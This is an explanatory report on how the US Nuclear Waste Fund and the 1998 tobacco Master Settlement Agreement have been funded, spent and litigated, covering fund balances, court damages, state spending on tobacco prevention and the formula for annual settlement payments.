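Interest now provides almost all of the fund's income. The Department of Energy gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | Fiscal year 2025 | 1983 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from nuclear utilities | 8 | 21,790 |
| Interest, investment gains and other revenues | 1,947 | 37,349 |
| Appropriations for weapons waste | 0 | 3,768 |
| Other appropriations from general funds | 8 | 36 |
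| **Total income** | **1,963** | **62,942** |
| **Total expenditure** | **22** | **11,513** |
| **Balance at the end of the period** | **51,435** | **51,435** |

The small payment from utilities in 2025 probably relates to the old one-time fees. Utilities still owed the fund $2.8 billion at the end of that year.

Of the $22 million that the Department spent, $7.9 million came from general taxes and went on temporary storage. The other $14 million or so came from the fund, which earned that much in less than three days. That money paid for programme staff, a little work related to Yucca Mountain, and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent panel that checks the Department's science.

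The fund earned more than $1.9 billion in interest in 2025, which is above GAO's 2011 estimate of the average yearly cost of building Yucca Mountain. On paper, the interest alone could now pay for a repository, but the comparison is rough because construction costs have risen since 2011.

The lifetime expenditure of $11.5 billion includes spending from the $3.8 billion in taxpayer money that Congress appropriated for weapons waste, and a small sum from other appropriations. Without that money, spending from the fund comes to about $7.7 billion, or 35 cents for every dollar that utilities have paid in. CBO counted $7.6 billion by the end of 2015, so only about $100 million has come out of the fund in the ten years since.

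According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025), the accounting firm KPMG found the fund's statements fair and found no breach of the laws and contracts it tested. Its one significant criticism was of weak controls over who could use the financial computer systems. Such an audit checks whether the Department has recorded the money correctly, not its progress on the repository, which is 27 years late.

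### Damages from a different account

The utilities can also sue for the cost of storing their fuel since the missed 1998 deadline, because the Standard Contract gave them an enforceable promise. The Court of Federal Claims hears claims for money against the government. In one early case, it awarded the owner of the Connecticut Yankee plant $8.4 million for fitting more fuel into its storage pool and $25.8 million for building a separate storage site. The court found that the owner would not have needed either if the government had removed fuel at any reasonable rate.

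Courts have held that the compensation comes from the Judgment Fund, so taxpayers in general pay it, including people who have never used nuclear power. If it came from the Nuclear Waste Fund, the government would be compensating the utilities with their own customers' fees, and less money would remain for the repository those customers had paid for.

The payments were $500 million in fiscal year 2024 and $1.1 billion in 2025, according to the memo on Hill Heat. The 2025 payments were about fifty times what the Department spent on the waste programme that year. The government has paid $12.2 billion in total, and the Department estimates the government could owe up to $44 billion more. Together, these sums come to about $56 billion, more than the balance of the Nuclear Waste Fund.

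A member of Congress who opposes money for a repository leaves more room in that year's budget for other programmes. The resulting damages do not use up that room, because they come from the Judgment Fund, which needs no yearly vote.

The utilities have to keep returning to court because the contract is still in force and their storage costs continue. *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the owner of Connecticut Yankee asked for a sixth round of damages in April 2026. Some owners of closed plants now have little left on their sites except spent fuel. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University reports that almost 100,000 metric tons of spent fuel remain at commercial sites, and that existing reactors will probably produce another 40,000 before their current licences end.

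The government has tried to reduce the damages by pointing to other money that the utilities hold. The latest dispute concerned three closed plants in New England: Connecticut Yankee, Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic. In *Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power Company v. The United States* (2024), the Court of Federal Claims awarded them a combined $145 million, and the government appealed.

The law required the owners to keep a trust fund, and its investment earnings had covered some of their storage costs. The government argued that it should not have to pay the costs those earnings had already covered, according to Law360's *Feds Want Nuke Trust Earnings To Offset DOE Breach Awards*. For example, if an owner spent $100 on storage and the trust's earnings covered $30 of it, the government wanted to pay $70.

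*Fed. Circ. Wary Of Both Sides In DOE Breach Damages Row* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of both sides when the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit heard the case in July 2026. In September they decided that the earnings could not reduce the damages, according to Fed Circuit Blog's introduction to the opinion, so the owners kept the full $145 million (Goldberg, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*). In an earlier case about a plant in Arkansas, Chief Judge Rader had similarly refused to subtract the owners' one-time fee from their damages.

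These rulings protect the utilities well. They currently pay no fee and can recover much of what they spend on storage, so they may have less reason to press Congress for a repository than they had in 2010. The contract doesn't similarly protect customers, who paid the fee through their electricity bills, or people living near the stored fuel. The courts have only awarded money, and after more than two decades of lawsuits the fuel is still at the plants.

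### The repair that the Blue Ribbon Commission proposed

The Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, for which Hezir wrote his paper, finished its work a few months before the court first ruled on the fee. All fifteen members supported that work, which included a plan to make the fund usable. The co-chairs, Hamilton and Scowcroft (2012), told a Senate committee in *Full Statement of Congressman Lee Hamilton and General Brent Scowcroft* that the government had made both the yearly fees and the unspent balance "effectively inaccessible to the waste program".

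The co-chairs proposed a repair in two steps. The first dealt with future fees and closely resembled Hezir's plan. As in that plan, utilities would pay the Treasury only what Congress appropriated each year, but an independent institution would hold the rest in a trust account. The co-chairs wanted this to happen quickly, preferably in fiscal year 2013, and did not think it needed a new law.

The second step dealt with the money already in the fund, then about $27 billion. Congress would create a federal corporation whose only task was to manage nuclear waste, and would transfer the balance to it. The corporation could spend the money without yearly appropriations, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, can spend its own income. The President would nominate the board members, the Senate would confirm them, and Congress would continue to oversee the corporation's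 work.

Hamilton and Scowcroft admitted that their plan, like Hezir's, would make the deficit look somewhat worse. But they argued that the government was bound by contract to deal with the fuel and would have to pay eventually. Each year of delay could add hundreds of millions of dollars to the damages.

Neither step took effect, probably for several reasons. The first needed the agreement of budget officials, who had objected to a similar change in 2004. It would also have increased the reported deficit, which the co-chairs acknowledged was worrying many people in Washington. The court order of 2013 then made the first step impossible, because once the fee was zero, the utilities had no surplus payments to put into a trust.

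The second step could still work today, but it requires much more of Congress, which would have to create the corporation and give up its yearly control over a balance that has almost doubled since 2012. The funding repair was also just one part of the commission's eight-part plan. Another part was to choose sites only with the consent of the states and communities involved, which conflicted with Congress's 1987 decision to study only Yucca Mountain. The Department accepted the idea of consent in its 2013 strategy and published a draft process for choosing sites in January 2017, but the law did not change.

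The co-chairs said that the core difficulty was finding a way to choose sites that the host communities could accept. The funding repair would have given steady money to an administration willing to build a site, but it would not have persuaded a state to host one.

### Reprocessing and the innovation campuses

Several states have since volunteered, but for a project that includes much more than a repository. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to express interest in hosting what it calls Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. Each campus could enrich uranium, make fuel and dispose of waste permanently. It could also reprocess spent fuel, separating out the plutonium and uranium so that reactors might use them again.

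On 28 July, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts. West Virginia joined them in September. On 1 December, the Department said it would begin drafting agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). Idaho officials said their talks were continuing.

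Reprocessing would be expensive, and some people have begun to look to the Nuclear Waste Fund to pay for it. Ross Matzkin-Bridger of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues against this in a commentary for the trade magazine POWER. He says that customers paid the fee to finance permanent disposal, and that every dollar spent on reprocessing would leave less for a repository. Reprocessing also creates several kinds of waste that need permanent disposal, so the government could use up the fund and still have to build a repository. He adds that someone could use the separated plutonium to make a nuclear weapon.

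The Department takes a much more favourable view of reuse. KXXV's *Texas A&M lands $5.4 million federal grant for nuclear waste recycling research* reports that James Danly, the deputy secretary, described spent fuel as an asset that keeps 98 percent of its useful value. He did not say that the fund should pay to recover that value. Matzkin-Bridger says that 99 percent of the material from reprocessing has remained unusable in practice. Both figures can be true, because fuel can contain a lot of energy that is too difficult or costly to use.

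Companies and plant owners have different interests in the plan. Oklo and Deep Isolation are partners in Oklahoma's application and would gain business from a campus. Deep Isolation proposes to drill steel-lined boreholes and place sealed canisters of waste in them horizontally. The state says private companies would pay for the campus, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). Matzkin-Bridger doubts that private investors would take on reprocessing, and says governments elsewhere have had to subsidise it heavily. Owners of closed plants mainly need someone to remove their fuel, whether or not it is reprocessed. A lawyer from Maine Yankee represented a group of them at a House hearing on the campuses on 15 September, where the Department, the Nuclear Energy Institute and state regulators also had witnesses.

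Matzkin-Bridger is reasonably concerned about the lifetime cost of reprocessing, which he puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if it were only $200 billion, the fund's present balance would cover about a quarter of it. Hamilton and Scowcroft had told the Senate that every form of reprocessing leaves waste that needs permanent disposal, and that it was too early for the government to commit to reprocessing.

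Whether this would count as diversion depends on how broadly one reads the fund's purpose. Supporters could describe reprocessing as a stage in treating waste, while Matzkin-Bridger sees it as a different project. The Department could not settle the matter by itself, because Congress must appropriate the money. That requirement kept the money from Yucca Mountain, but it also gives the fund some protection from other uses. The protection is limited, since Congress could widen the fund's purpose and appropriate the money in the same law.

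A new law could also bring back the fee. Congress must approve a new disposal site before any of the campuses can go ahead, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026). If Congress approved one as part of a new waste plan, it would probably satisfy one of the conditions in the 2013 order. The Secretary could then assess the plan's cost and decide whether the fund needed more money. If Congress also required the fund to cover reprocessing, the existing balance would be much less likely to be enough. Matzkin-Bridger similarly warns that utilities could come under pressure to refill the fund and pass the cost on to customers.

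Local opposition has begun. The environmental group HEAL Utah says the project is really an invitation to send the nation's nuclear waste to Utah. Idaho's governor has promised to protect a large aquifer in that state. These objections resemble Nevada's, but the states now in talks chose to apply, and Utah's proposal includes a permanent repository. Utah legislators are drafting bills to exempt the campus from state restrictions on high-level waste.

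In its first request to the states, the Department expected some facilities to open around 2027. Its December announcement set no dates for finishing the agreements, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. Jeff Starling, a former Oklahoma energy secretary helping with the state's bid, said in November that nuclear power had support in both parties. But he did not know whether the incoming Congress would pass the law the campuses need, KGOU's *Hurdles remain in Oklahoma's path to nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) reported.

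## The 1998 tobacco settlement and its missing spending rule

Like the utilities' Standard Contract, the tobacco settlement is a contract that its parties can enforce. The states can go to court if the cigarette makers fail to pay, but the health groups that expected the states to spend the money on prevention are not parties to the settlement.

### What the states sued for

From the mid-1990s, more than 40 states sued the large cigarette makers. They alleged that the companies had hidden what they knew about the dangers of smoking, manipulated nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted, and conspired to keep less addictive products off the market. The states wanted to recover medical costs, much of them paid by Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together.

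Viscusi and Hersch point out that the states claimed the gross cost to Medicaid alone. Suppose a smoker needs $10,000 of extra treatment under Medicaid but dies early, which saves the state $12,000 in pensions and nursing care. The gross cost is $10,000, but the state is $2,000 better off overall. Viscusi had earlier estimated that smoking did save money on balance. That weakens the states' claim to have lost money, but it is a poor reason for them not to reduce smoking, because it counts an early death as a saving.

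In 1997 the state attorneys general negotiated a national settlement with the tobacco industry, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in June 1998. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies, on terms that *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes as much weaker than the 1997 deal. Lisa Shames of GAO told a Senate committee that the companies were expected to pay about $200 billion over the first 25 years (Shames (2007), in *Tobacco Settlement*).

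The negotiators divided this money largely according to past medical costs. Half of the formula depended on a state's share of smoking-related Medicaid spending, and half on its share of other medical spending on smoking-related illness (Singhal 2006, *Special Interest Groups and the Allocation of Public Funds*). A state with 2 percent of the Medicaid costs and 4 percent of the other costs would therefore get about 3 percent of the payments. Negotiators made only small adjustments to the results. A state's planned spending on smoking prevention was not part of the formula.

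### What the agreement required

The agreement opens with recitals, which set out the parties' reasons for signing. One reason, according to the Idaho Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* (2018), was to give the states and their citizens "significant funding for the advancement of public health". Recitals can help a court interpret a contract, but they do not usually create duties, and no later clause specified what the states had to spend their payments on.

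One clause bars the tobacco companies from supporting "the diversion of any proceeds of this settlement" to uses unrelated to tobacco or health. The clause restricts only the companies, so a legislature could spend the money on roads without breaking the agreement, even though a cigarette maker that lobbied for that spending would be in breach.

The negotiators did reserve a small part of the money. They required the companies to pay a new national foundation $25 million a year for ten years, plus a base amount of $1.45 billion over five years for its public education fund. An escrow agent passed this money to the foundation, so it never went through a state budget. The contract listed the foundation's purposes, banned it from lobbying, and limited the education fund to teaching the public about the harm from tobacco. The foundation still exists as the Truth Initiative, according to US Tobacco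 Atlas' *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*. The base payments to the foundation came to $1.7 billion, less than 1 percent of the $206 billion that the states expected by 2025.

The attorneys general may have lacked the power to do the same with the rest. They could sign a settlement, but legislatures decide how states spend money. The agreement let an attorney general drop the section on the foundation if state law did not allow the state to join it. A rule that bound every future legislature would probably have faced more serious legal objections.

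Other clauses make it hard for anyone to enforce an informal promise. Only the states and the companies that the settlement released from legal claims can enforce it. The agreement replaces all earlier written or oral understandings on the subject, and nobody may use public statements about it as evidence in court, except in a dispute over the agreement itself. If an attorney general had promised on television to spend half the money on helping smokers quit, a health charity could not have used the agreement to hold the state to that promise. The companies could not have done so either, because the agreement has no spending rule, and they have little reason to want more advertising against smoking.

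Public statements about the 1998 settlement were more hopeful than its terms justified. CancerNetwork's *state tobacco settlement funds not being spent vigorous tobacco control efforts* reports that many officials welcomed it as a significant step towards reducing tobacco use. Michael Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, later told the New York Times, in a remark Singhal quotes, that spending the money on other things was "moral treason". He blamed "legislatures and governors who were not even in this fight". Mississippi had settled separately, but his complaint also applied to the 1998 agreement, because the officials who won the money did not control it.

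Many states then wrote their own rules. According to Shames, voters in six states and legislatures in 30 restricted how the payments could be used. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2001) reported that some legislatures required the payments to add to existing state funds rather than replace them. By 2003, however, GAO found that about half of the 46 states had changed how they made decisions about the money since fiscal year 2001, most often by passing a new law.

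### Where the money went

Congress required GAO to report each year on what the 46 states did with the payments. The states received $52.6 billion from fiscal year 2000 to 2005, about $36.5 billion directly from the companies and $16 billion from investors who bought bonds backed by later payments. The table shows how the states allocated the money, including interest, according to Shames.

| Use | Billions of dollars | Share (percent) |
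|---|---|---|
| Health care | 16.8 | 30.0 |
| Budget shortfalls | 12.8 | 22.9 |
| Not allocated to a specific use | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| General purposes | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Infrastructure | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Education | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Debt service on the bonds | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Tobacco-growing regions and growers | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Tobacco control | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Social services, reserves and tax cuts | 2.4 | 4.3 |

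The states gave slightly less to tobacco control, which includes programmes to prevent smoking and help smokers quit, than to tobacco growers and the regions where they farm. Health care received the most. It included Medicaid and the treatment of cancer, heart disease and lung disease, so most of this spending was more closely connected to the lawsuits than spending on roads or schools was.

The states divided the money very differently from year to year. In fiscal year 2004 they used 44 percent to cover budget shortfalls and 20 percent for health care, according to GAO. GAO's *Tobacco Settlement* (2006) reported that in 2005 shortfalls took only 4 percent, while health care rose to 32 percent and debt service rose from 9 to 24 percent. But the states had sold far fewer bonds in 2005 and had less money to divide, so the $1.9 billion they gave to health care was their smallest annual amount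 in the period.

Individual states made very different choices in 2005:

- Nevada put about $33 million into education, chiefly scholarships for residents who attended its own colleges and universities.
- Kentucky used $6.1 million to pay debts on such things as water projects and rural development.
- Massachusetts put nearly $255 million, almost its whole payment, into its general fund.
- Pennsylvania spent over $326 million on health care, including insurance for adults and care for patients who could not pay.
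- Wyoming was the only state to give tobacco control more than a third of its money.

Twelve states gave tobacco control nothing that year. None of these choices broke the agreement.

### Spending on prevention since 1999

GAO's yearly reports ended in 2006, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, has continued to track what states spend on preventing tobacco use and helping smokers quit. The figures below come from its *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending FY1999*, cover only state money, and are not adjusted for inflation.

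| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 300.1 |
| 2002 | 749.7 |
| 2005 | 538.2 |
| 2008 | 717.2 |
| 2012 | 456.7 |
| 2017 | 491.6 |
| 2018 | 721.6 |
| 2025 | 764.8 |
| 2026 | 728.6 |

State spending more than doubled in the three years after 1999, fell by 39 percent by 2012 and then recovered. In nominal dollars, the 2025 figure is the highest in the series, but the recovery is much weaker after inflation. Assuming, roughly, that prices rose by an average of 2.5 percent a year, the states would have needed almost $1.4 billion in 2026 to match their 2002 spending, and they spent a little over half of that.

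The totals also depend on what researchers count. *State Tobacco Control Program Spending* (Huang, Walton and colleagues, 2015) puts the states' 2011 spending at about $658 million, whereas the Campaign's figure for that year is $517.9 million.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' best-known comparison is that the states will spend only 3.4 percent of their tobacco revenue on prevention in 2026. Its report *Broken Promises to Our Children* puts that revenue at $21.7 billion, which includes tobacco taxes as well as settlement payments. States would collect those taxes even if they had never sued the companies, so the 3.4 percent is not the share of settlement money that goes to prevention.

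The share of settlement money that goes to prevention is harder to work out, because taxes also pay for some of the $728.6 million in prevention funding. If, hypothetically, $6 billion of the $21.7 billion came from the settlement, at most about 12 percent of that $6 billion would go to prevention.

In fiscal year 2004, GAO counted $223 million of settlement money for tobacco control in 46 states, while the Campaign counted $542.8 million from all state sources nationwide. The two counts differ in coverage, but they suggest that more than half the tobacco control money came from sources other than the settlement. The Campaign's 3.4 percent is close to GAO's 3.5 percent for 2000 to 2005 only by coincidence, and GAO's figure is still the best direct measure of how much of the settlement went to tobacco control.

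The share of combined revenue that states spend on tobacco control can also rise because revenue falls. In 2013 they spent $459.5 million of $25.7 billion, or 1.8 percent, according to *Current Cigarette Smoking Among Adults*. If revenue had stayed at that level, the 2026 spending would have been 2.8 percent of it.

### Why some states spent more than others

*State expenditures for tobacco-control programs and the tobacco settlement*, an early study by Gross, Soffer and colleagues, examined whether the settlement had made much difference to state programmes. It compared states' tobacco control budgets for fiscal year 2001 with the settlement money they received and with data on their economies and health. The average state received $28.35 per person from the settlement and allocated about 6 percent of it, or about $1.70, to tobacco control. This was less than half of the $3.49 per person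 that the average state spent on tobacco control from all sources. State spending ranged from $0.10 to $15.47 per person.

Only six states met the spending guidelines of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Fifteen had taken steps to use settlement money to balance their budgets, according to California Healthline's *Few States Spend Settlement Funds on Tobacco-Control Programs*. Although states can differ widely in a single year, comparing them does not easily show what a state would have spent without the settlement.

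Monica Singhal, an economist then at Harvard, addressed that question by comparing state spending before and after the money arrived. These results come from her 2006 working paper; the *Journal of Public Economics* published a later version in 2008. The settlement was a good test because states could spend the payments on anything and past medical costs largely determined how much each state received. If legislators treated the payments like any other income, an extra dollar from the settlement should have raised tobacco control spending no more than an extra dollar of state income did.

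In simplified form, she estimated this equation for each state and year, with all amounts per person:

*tobacco control spending = a + b × after + c × settlement money + d × income*

Here *a* is the state's usual level of spending, and *after* equals 1 for the years after the payments began and 0 before. Settlement money and income are measured as differences from that year's average across the states, so *b* is the average rise in spending after the payments began. The coefficients *c* and *d* are how much more a state spent on tobacco control for each extra dollar of settlement money or income.

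She found that *b* was about $3, *c* was about 20 cents and *d* was close to zero. A state that received the average payment, about $24 per person, therefore raised its spending by about $3. A state that received $11 would have raised it by about 40 cents, and one that received $40 by more than $6. The states treated settlement money differently from other income, even though no rule required it.

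These results are consistent with GAO's 3.5 percent. Singhal compared states to estimate that an extra dollar of settlement money raised tobacco control spending by 20 cents, while GAO's figure is the share of all the settlement money that was allocated to tobacco control. She also counted state money from other sources, and her main results cover only the first years after the payments began.

Most states had started from almost nothing, and the median state went from zero to $2.30 per person. A state with no programme had no old spending to replace with new money, so supplantation is an unlikely explanation for the low totals in most states. It could still have happened in the few states that had large programmes before the settlement, though their average spending also rose.

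### Did states repay the groups that helped them?

Singhal's explanation is that politicians were rewarding the health groups that had helped win the lawsuits. A group has less reason to help a state win money again if the state spent the first windfall on something else.

In her model, the government chooses between rewarding a group and breaking an unwritten deal with it. Suppose a government gains 7 points from spending a windfall as the group wants and 10 from spending it as it likes. If it breaks the deal, it gets 10 now but nothing later, because groups stop helping. If it keeps the deal, it gets 7 now and can take 10 from the next windfall. The government will keep the deal if it values a point in the next period at more than 0.3 points today, since at 0.3 the two choices are equal (7 + 0.3 × 10 = 10).

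The model predicts that states that never sued should have spent less on tobacco control, since health groups had done less to win those states' money. Singhal found that these seven states raised their spending by an average of $1.41 per person, compared with $3.45 in the states that sued. But four of the seven, Kentucky, North Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia, were major tobacco producers. When she excluded the main tobacco-producing states, the gap was still large but no longer statistically significant, so the tobacco industry's local importance may explain part of it.

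States with Republican governors spent about 5 cents of each extra settlement dollar on tobacco control, compared with 37 cents in states with Democratic governors. As Singhal had expected, the gap narrowed when governors could run for re-election or faced a state senate controlled by the other party. She warned that the sample was small. Contrary to another prediction, governors' spending did not vary with how near the next election was.

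The need for prevention seems to have made little difference to spending, since neither smoking rates nor the CDC's recommendation for each state had a significant effect. This weakens the case for expecting legislatures to direct unrestricted money to the places that need it most. Singhal argues that a cause is more likely to get money if an organized group helped raise that money and may be needed again.

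### Did the states break a promise?

In January 2002 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups accused most states of breaking a promise to spend "a significant portion" of the settlement money on prevention (*Report Shows Most States Falling Short in Using Tobacco Settlement Funds*, 2002). The agreement does not contain that promise. It is fair to criticize officials who broke their own public commitments, but officials who only praised the settlement as a step against smoking did not commit to spending a certain share of it on prevention.

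The states can also argue that the companies were paying them back. Suppose a state had taken $100 million from schools to treat smokers. If it later received $100 million from the companies and spent it on schools, it would be replacing the money it took. GAO also describes the payments as reimbursement for health care costs. On this view, even using the money to balance a budget could be reasonable, since Medicaid costs had helped to strain state budgets.

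This argument is stronger for the early payments than for later ones. Under the agreement, each payment settles claims for "the year of payment or earlier years", so the companies are also compensating the states for costs that continue to arise. A state can use the money to reduce those costs by helping people quit smoking. The repayment argument may justify spending the money elsewhere, but it does not show that this is the best use.

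The settlement also reduced smoking independently of state programmes. Cigarette consumption fell by about 6.5 percent in 1999, mostly because the companies raised their prices after the agreement took effect, according to Shames. Programmes funded by the settlement could not have caused the fall, because the first payments did not reach the states until December of that year. The price rises would have reduced smoking however the states spent the money, so the fall is not evidence that they spent it well.

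Critics usually judge the states against the CDC's recommended spending, which is $3.3 billion a year for all states combined. That is about 15 percent of the states' total tobacco revenue in 2026. The states will spend 22 percent of the recommended amount, and Maine is the only one that meets its own target. Seventeen states spend less than a tenth of what the CDC recommends for them.

In 2005 the states' $538 million was about a third of the CDC's recommended minimum, then $1.6 billion. The 2026 sum is larger but covers a smaller share, because the CDC's recommendation is now much higher. That recommendation is an estimate of what an effective programme costs, and the states never agreed to pay it. It does not show whether a dollar for tobacco control does more good than a dollar for vaccines or prenatal care.

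Health researchers have disagreed about that comparison. The trade publication article *Study finds rate of return on tobacco dollars is best* reported on research that favoured spending the money on other health programmes. Peter Bach, who worked on the study with Gross, told the same publication that states were missing "a tremendous opportunity to save lives". A state that spent its payments on other effective health care would be easier to defend than one that used them for tax cuts, even if both had neglected smoking.

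It is therefore fair to say that the states diverted money that many people expected them to spend on prevention. They diverted earmarked money only where they broke a restriction of their own that was still in force. The difference matters because anyone challenging a diversion in court needs a rule that the state has broken.

### What prevention programmes achieve

The case for spending more depends on evidence that the programmes work. Huang and colleagues summarize earlier research showing that cigarette sales fell more in states that invested more in tobacco control than in the country as a whole, and that smoking declined faster as spending rose. This pattern alone does not prove that the programmes caused the decline, because states that spend more may differ in other ways, such as having higher taxes or voters who already dislike smoking.

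California has a longer record, having begun a large tobacco control programme, funded by a tobacco tax, in 1989. Lightwood and Glantz (2013), in *The Effect of the California Tobacco Control Program on Smoking Prevalence*, compared the state with control states through 2008. They modelled how each state's cumulative tobacco control funding affected the number of smokers and how much each one smoked, and how those changes affected health spending. Their earlier work had found that the programme reduced both cigarette consumption and health care costs per person. Using cumulative funding makes sense because an advertising campaign or a quit line may affect smoking for years, but the results still depend on how closely the control states match what would have happened in California without the programme.

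The choice of dates can greatly affect a simpler comparison, as it does for Washington State. The state spent 19 cents per person on tobacco control in 2000, $2.51 in 2001 and $4.81 in 2005, according to *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State*. Between 2001 and 2005, the share of its adults who smoked fell 4.9 percentage points, from 22.5 to 17.6 percent, which was more than twice the national fall from 22.7 to 20.9 percent.

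But Washington's rate was only 20.7 percent in 2000 and rose in 2001. Measured from 2000, it fell by 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 nationally, a much smaller advantage. The state and national figures also come from different surveys, and changes in cigarette taxes could have affected smoking at the same time. The data are consistent with a successful programme, but they do not show how much of the decline it caused.

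The research gives good reason to think that sustained programmes reduce smoking, but the size of the effect is less clear, as is whether every state needs to spend what the CDC recommends. Interrupted funding is a particular problem if the benefits build up over several years. A state that doubles its budget after a settlement and halves it in the next recession may lose staff and local partners just as the programme begins to work.

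Some states were already paying for these programmes in another way. Minnesota started one in 1985, and California, Massachusetts and Arizona used ballot initiatives to raise tobacco taxes and reserve part of the revenue for tobacco control, according to *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales*. Voters in those three states approved the purpose of the money along with the tax. The 1998 settlement gave the states far more money but left each legislature to decide later how to spend it.

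The states have also relied on the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which provided money and technical assistance to every state. In 2025 the federal government moved to eliminate the office, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids has asked Congress to restore its funding. The states have not made up for the loss, and their own spending on prevention fell by $36.2 million in 2026. Tobacco companies spend more than $8.6 billion a year on marketing, nearly twelve times as much as the states spend on prevention.

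## States that sold their future tobacco payments

Many states sold some or all of their future annual payments from the cigarette companies to investors, raising $16 billion from 2000 to 2005. Investors' offers depended on how much the companies were likely to owe in later years, which is determined mainly by how many cigarettes they sell.

### The formula for a yearly payment

The companies start from a base amount, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion a year from 2018, according to the text of the agreement on the website of the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds. An auditor then adjusts it. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the formula is:

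*payment = base amount × (1 + inflation) × (1 − 0.98 × fall in sales) × (1 − market share adjustment)*

The inflation adjustment rises every year by 3 percent or by the increase in consumer prices, whichever is greater. This formula has favored the states. Consumer prices rose by roughly 100 percent between the end of 1998 and the end of 2025, but the adjustment reached 144 percent, according to *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026) by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG helps the states administer the agreement.

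The sales adjustment lowers the payment when cigarette shipments fall. The auditor compares the number of cigarettes that the largest companies shipped in the previous year with their 1997 level of about 476 billion. If shipments are 10 percent below that level, the payment falls by 9.8 percent. The companies give back part of this reduction if their profits have grown enough.

The market share adjustment accounts for competition from cigarette makers that never joined the agreement. Those makers don't owe the yearly payments, so they can charge less and take customers from the companies that do. If the participating companies lose more than two percentage points of the market, each further point can cut their payments by 3 percent (the rate changes after very large losses). The cut applies only if a firm of economists finds that the agreement was a significant cause of the loss.

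Suppose a state's base payment is $100 million and a 50 percent inflation adjustment raises it to $150 million. Shipments are 40 percent below their base level, which reduces the payment by 39.2 percent, to $91.2 million. The companies have also lost seven points of market share. The first two points don't affect the payment, but the other five reduce it by a further 15 percent, to $77.5 million.

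For the actual 2026 payment, inflation had raised the $9 billion base to about $22 billion, but the fall in smoking cut that to about $5.4 billion. The largest companies shipped 109.9 billion cigarettes in 2025, 77 percent below the base volume, according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999 2025* (2026). The states and territories had received $5.07 billion by 21 April, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). Smaller adjustments and payments from other companies account for the difference.

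| Payment year | Cigarettes shipped the year before (billions) | Total payments (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 339.1 | 6.38 |
| 2015 | 226.6 | 5.98 |
| 2020 | 183.2 | 6.11 |
| 2026 | 109.9 | 5.07 |

For about fifteen years, inflation adjustments and higher base amounts largely made up for falling sales. They no longer do, because shipments fell by 40 percent between 2020 and 2025. After inflation, the 2026 payments were worth less than half of those in 2005.

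Some of the lost sales went to other cigarette makers. The largest companies' shipments fell by 73 percent from 1999 to 2025, while the whole market shrank by 64 percent.

### Disputes over what the companies owe

A state can avoid the market share adjustment if it has and diligently enforces a law that removes the outside makers' price advantage. Its part of the cut then moves to the states that have not done so. If two identical states each face a cut of $13.7 million and one proves that it enforced its law, the other loses $27.4 million.

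States and companies have argued for years about which states were diligent, and the companies have held back some of the disputed money. In one deal, the companies settled with 19 states and released $4 billion (CSP Daily News, *Tobacco Cos. Forge Deal Over MSA Disputes*). Washington State recovered more than $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and other companies, then agreed to accept about $66 million from Philip Morris (The Seattle Medium, *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris*). Part of a given year's payment may therefore reach those who depend on it much later.

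A city's lawsuit could also reduce its state's payments. Baltimore sued the tobacco companies in 2022 over discarded cigarette filters, which it says cost more than $5 million a year to clear from its streets. The Daily Record (2026) reported that the companies argued the 1998 agreement prevented the suit. They also wanted to deduct any damages they owed the city from their yearly payments to Maryland.

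The Circuit Court for Baltimore City rejected this in November 2026. It found that the companies cannot deduct the damages because the agreement does not cover the city's environmental claims, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Maryland Court Rules Tobacco Companies Can’t Offset Litter Lawsuit* (2026). The same court had earlier held that Maryland's attorney general had no authority to act for the city when he negotiated the settlement, according to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of legislation and court cases.

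The immediate risk to Maryland was modest, since the state received $136 million in 2026. But if the companies had won, other cities could have sued and left their states to bear the cost. Maryland's attorney general says the ruling is the first in the country on this question. It comes from a trial court, so judges in other states don't have to follow it. It also doesn't protect Maryland from falling cigarette sales.

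### How a state sells its payments

Securitization is the sale of bonds that a borrower repays from a future stream of income. Washington State's 2002 sale followed the usual steps. The state created a public corporation, the Tobacco Settlement Authority, which sold bonds to investors. The corporation used the proceeds to buy part of the state's future tobacco payments, which gave the state cash it could spend at once.

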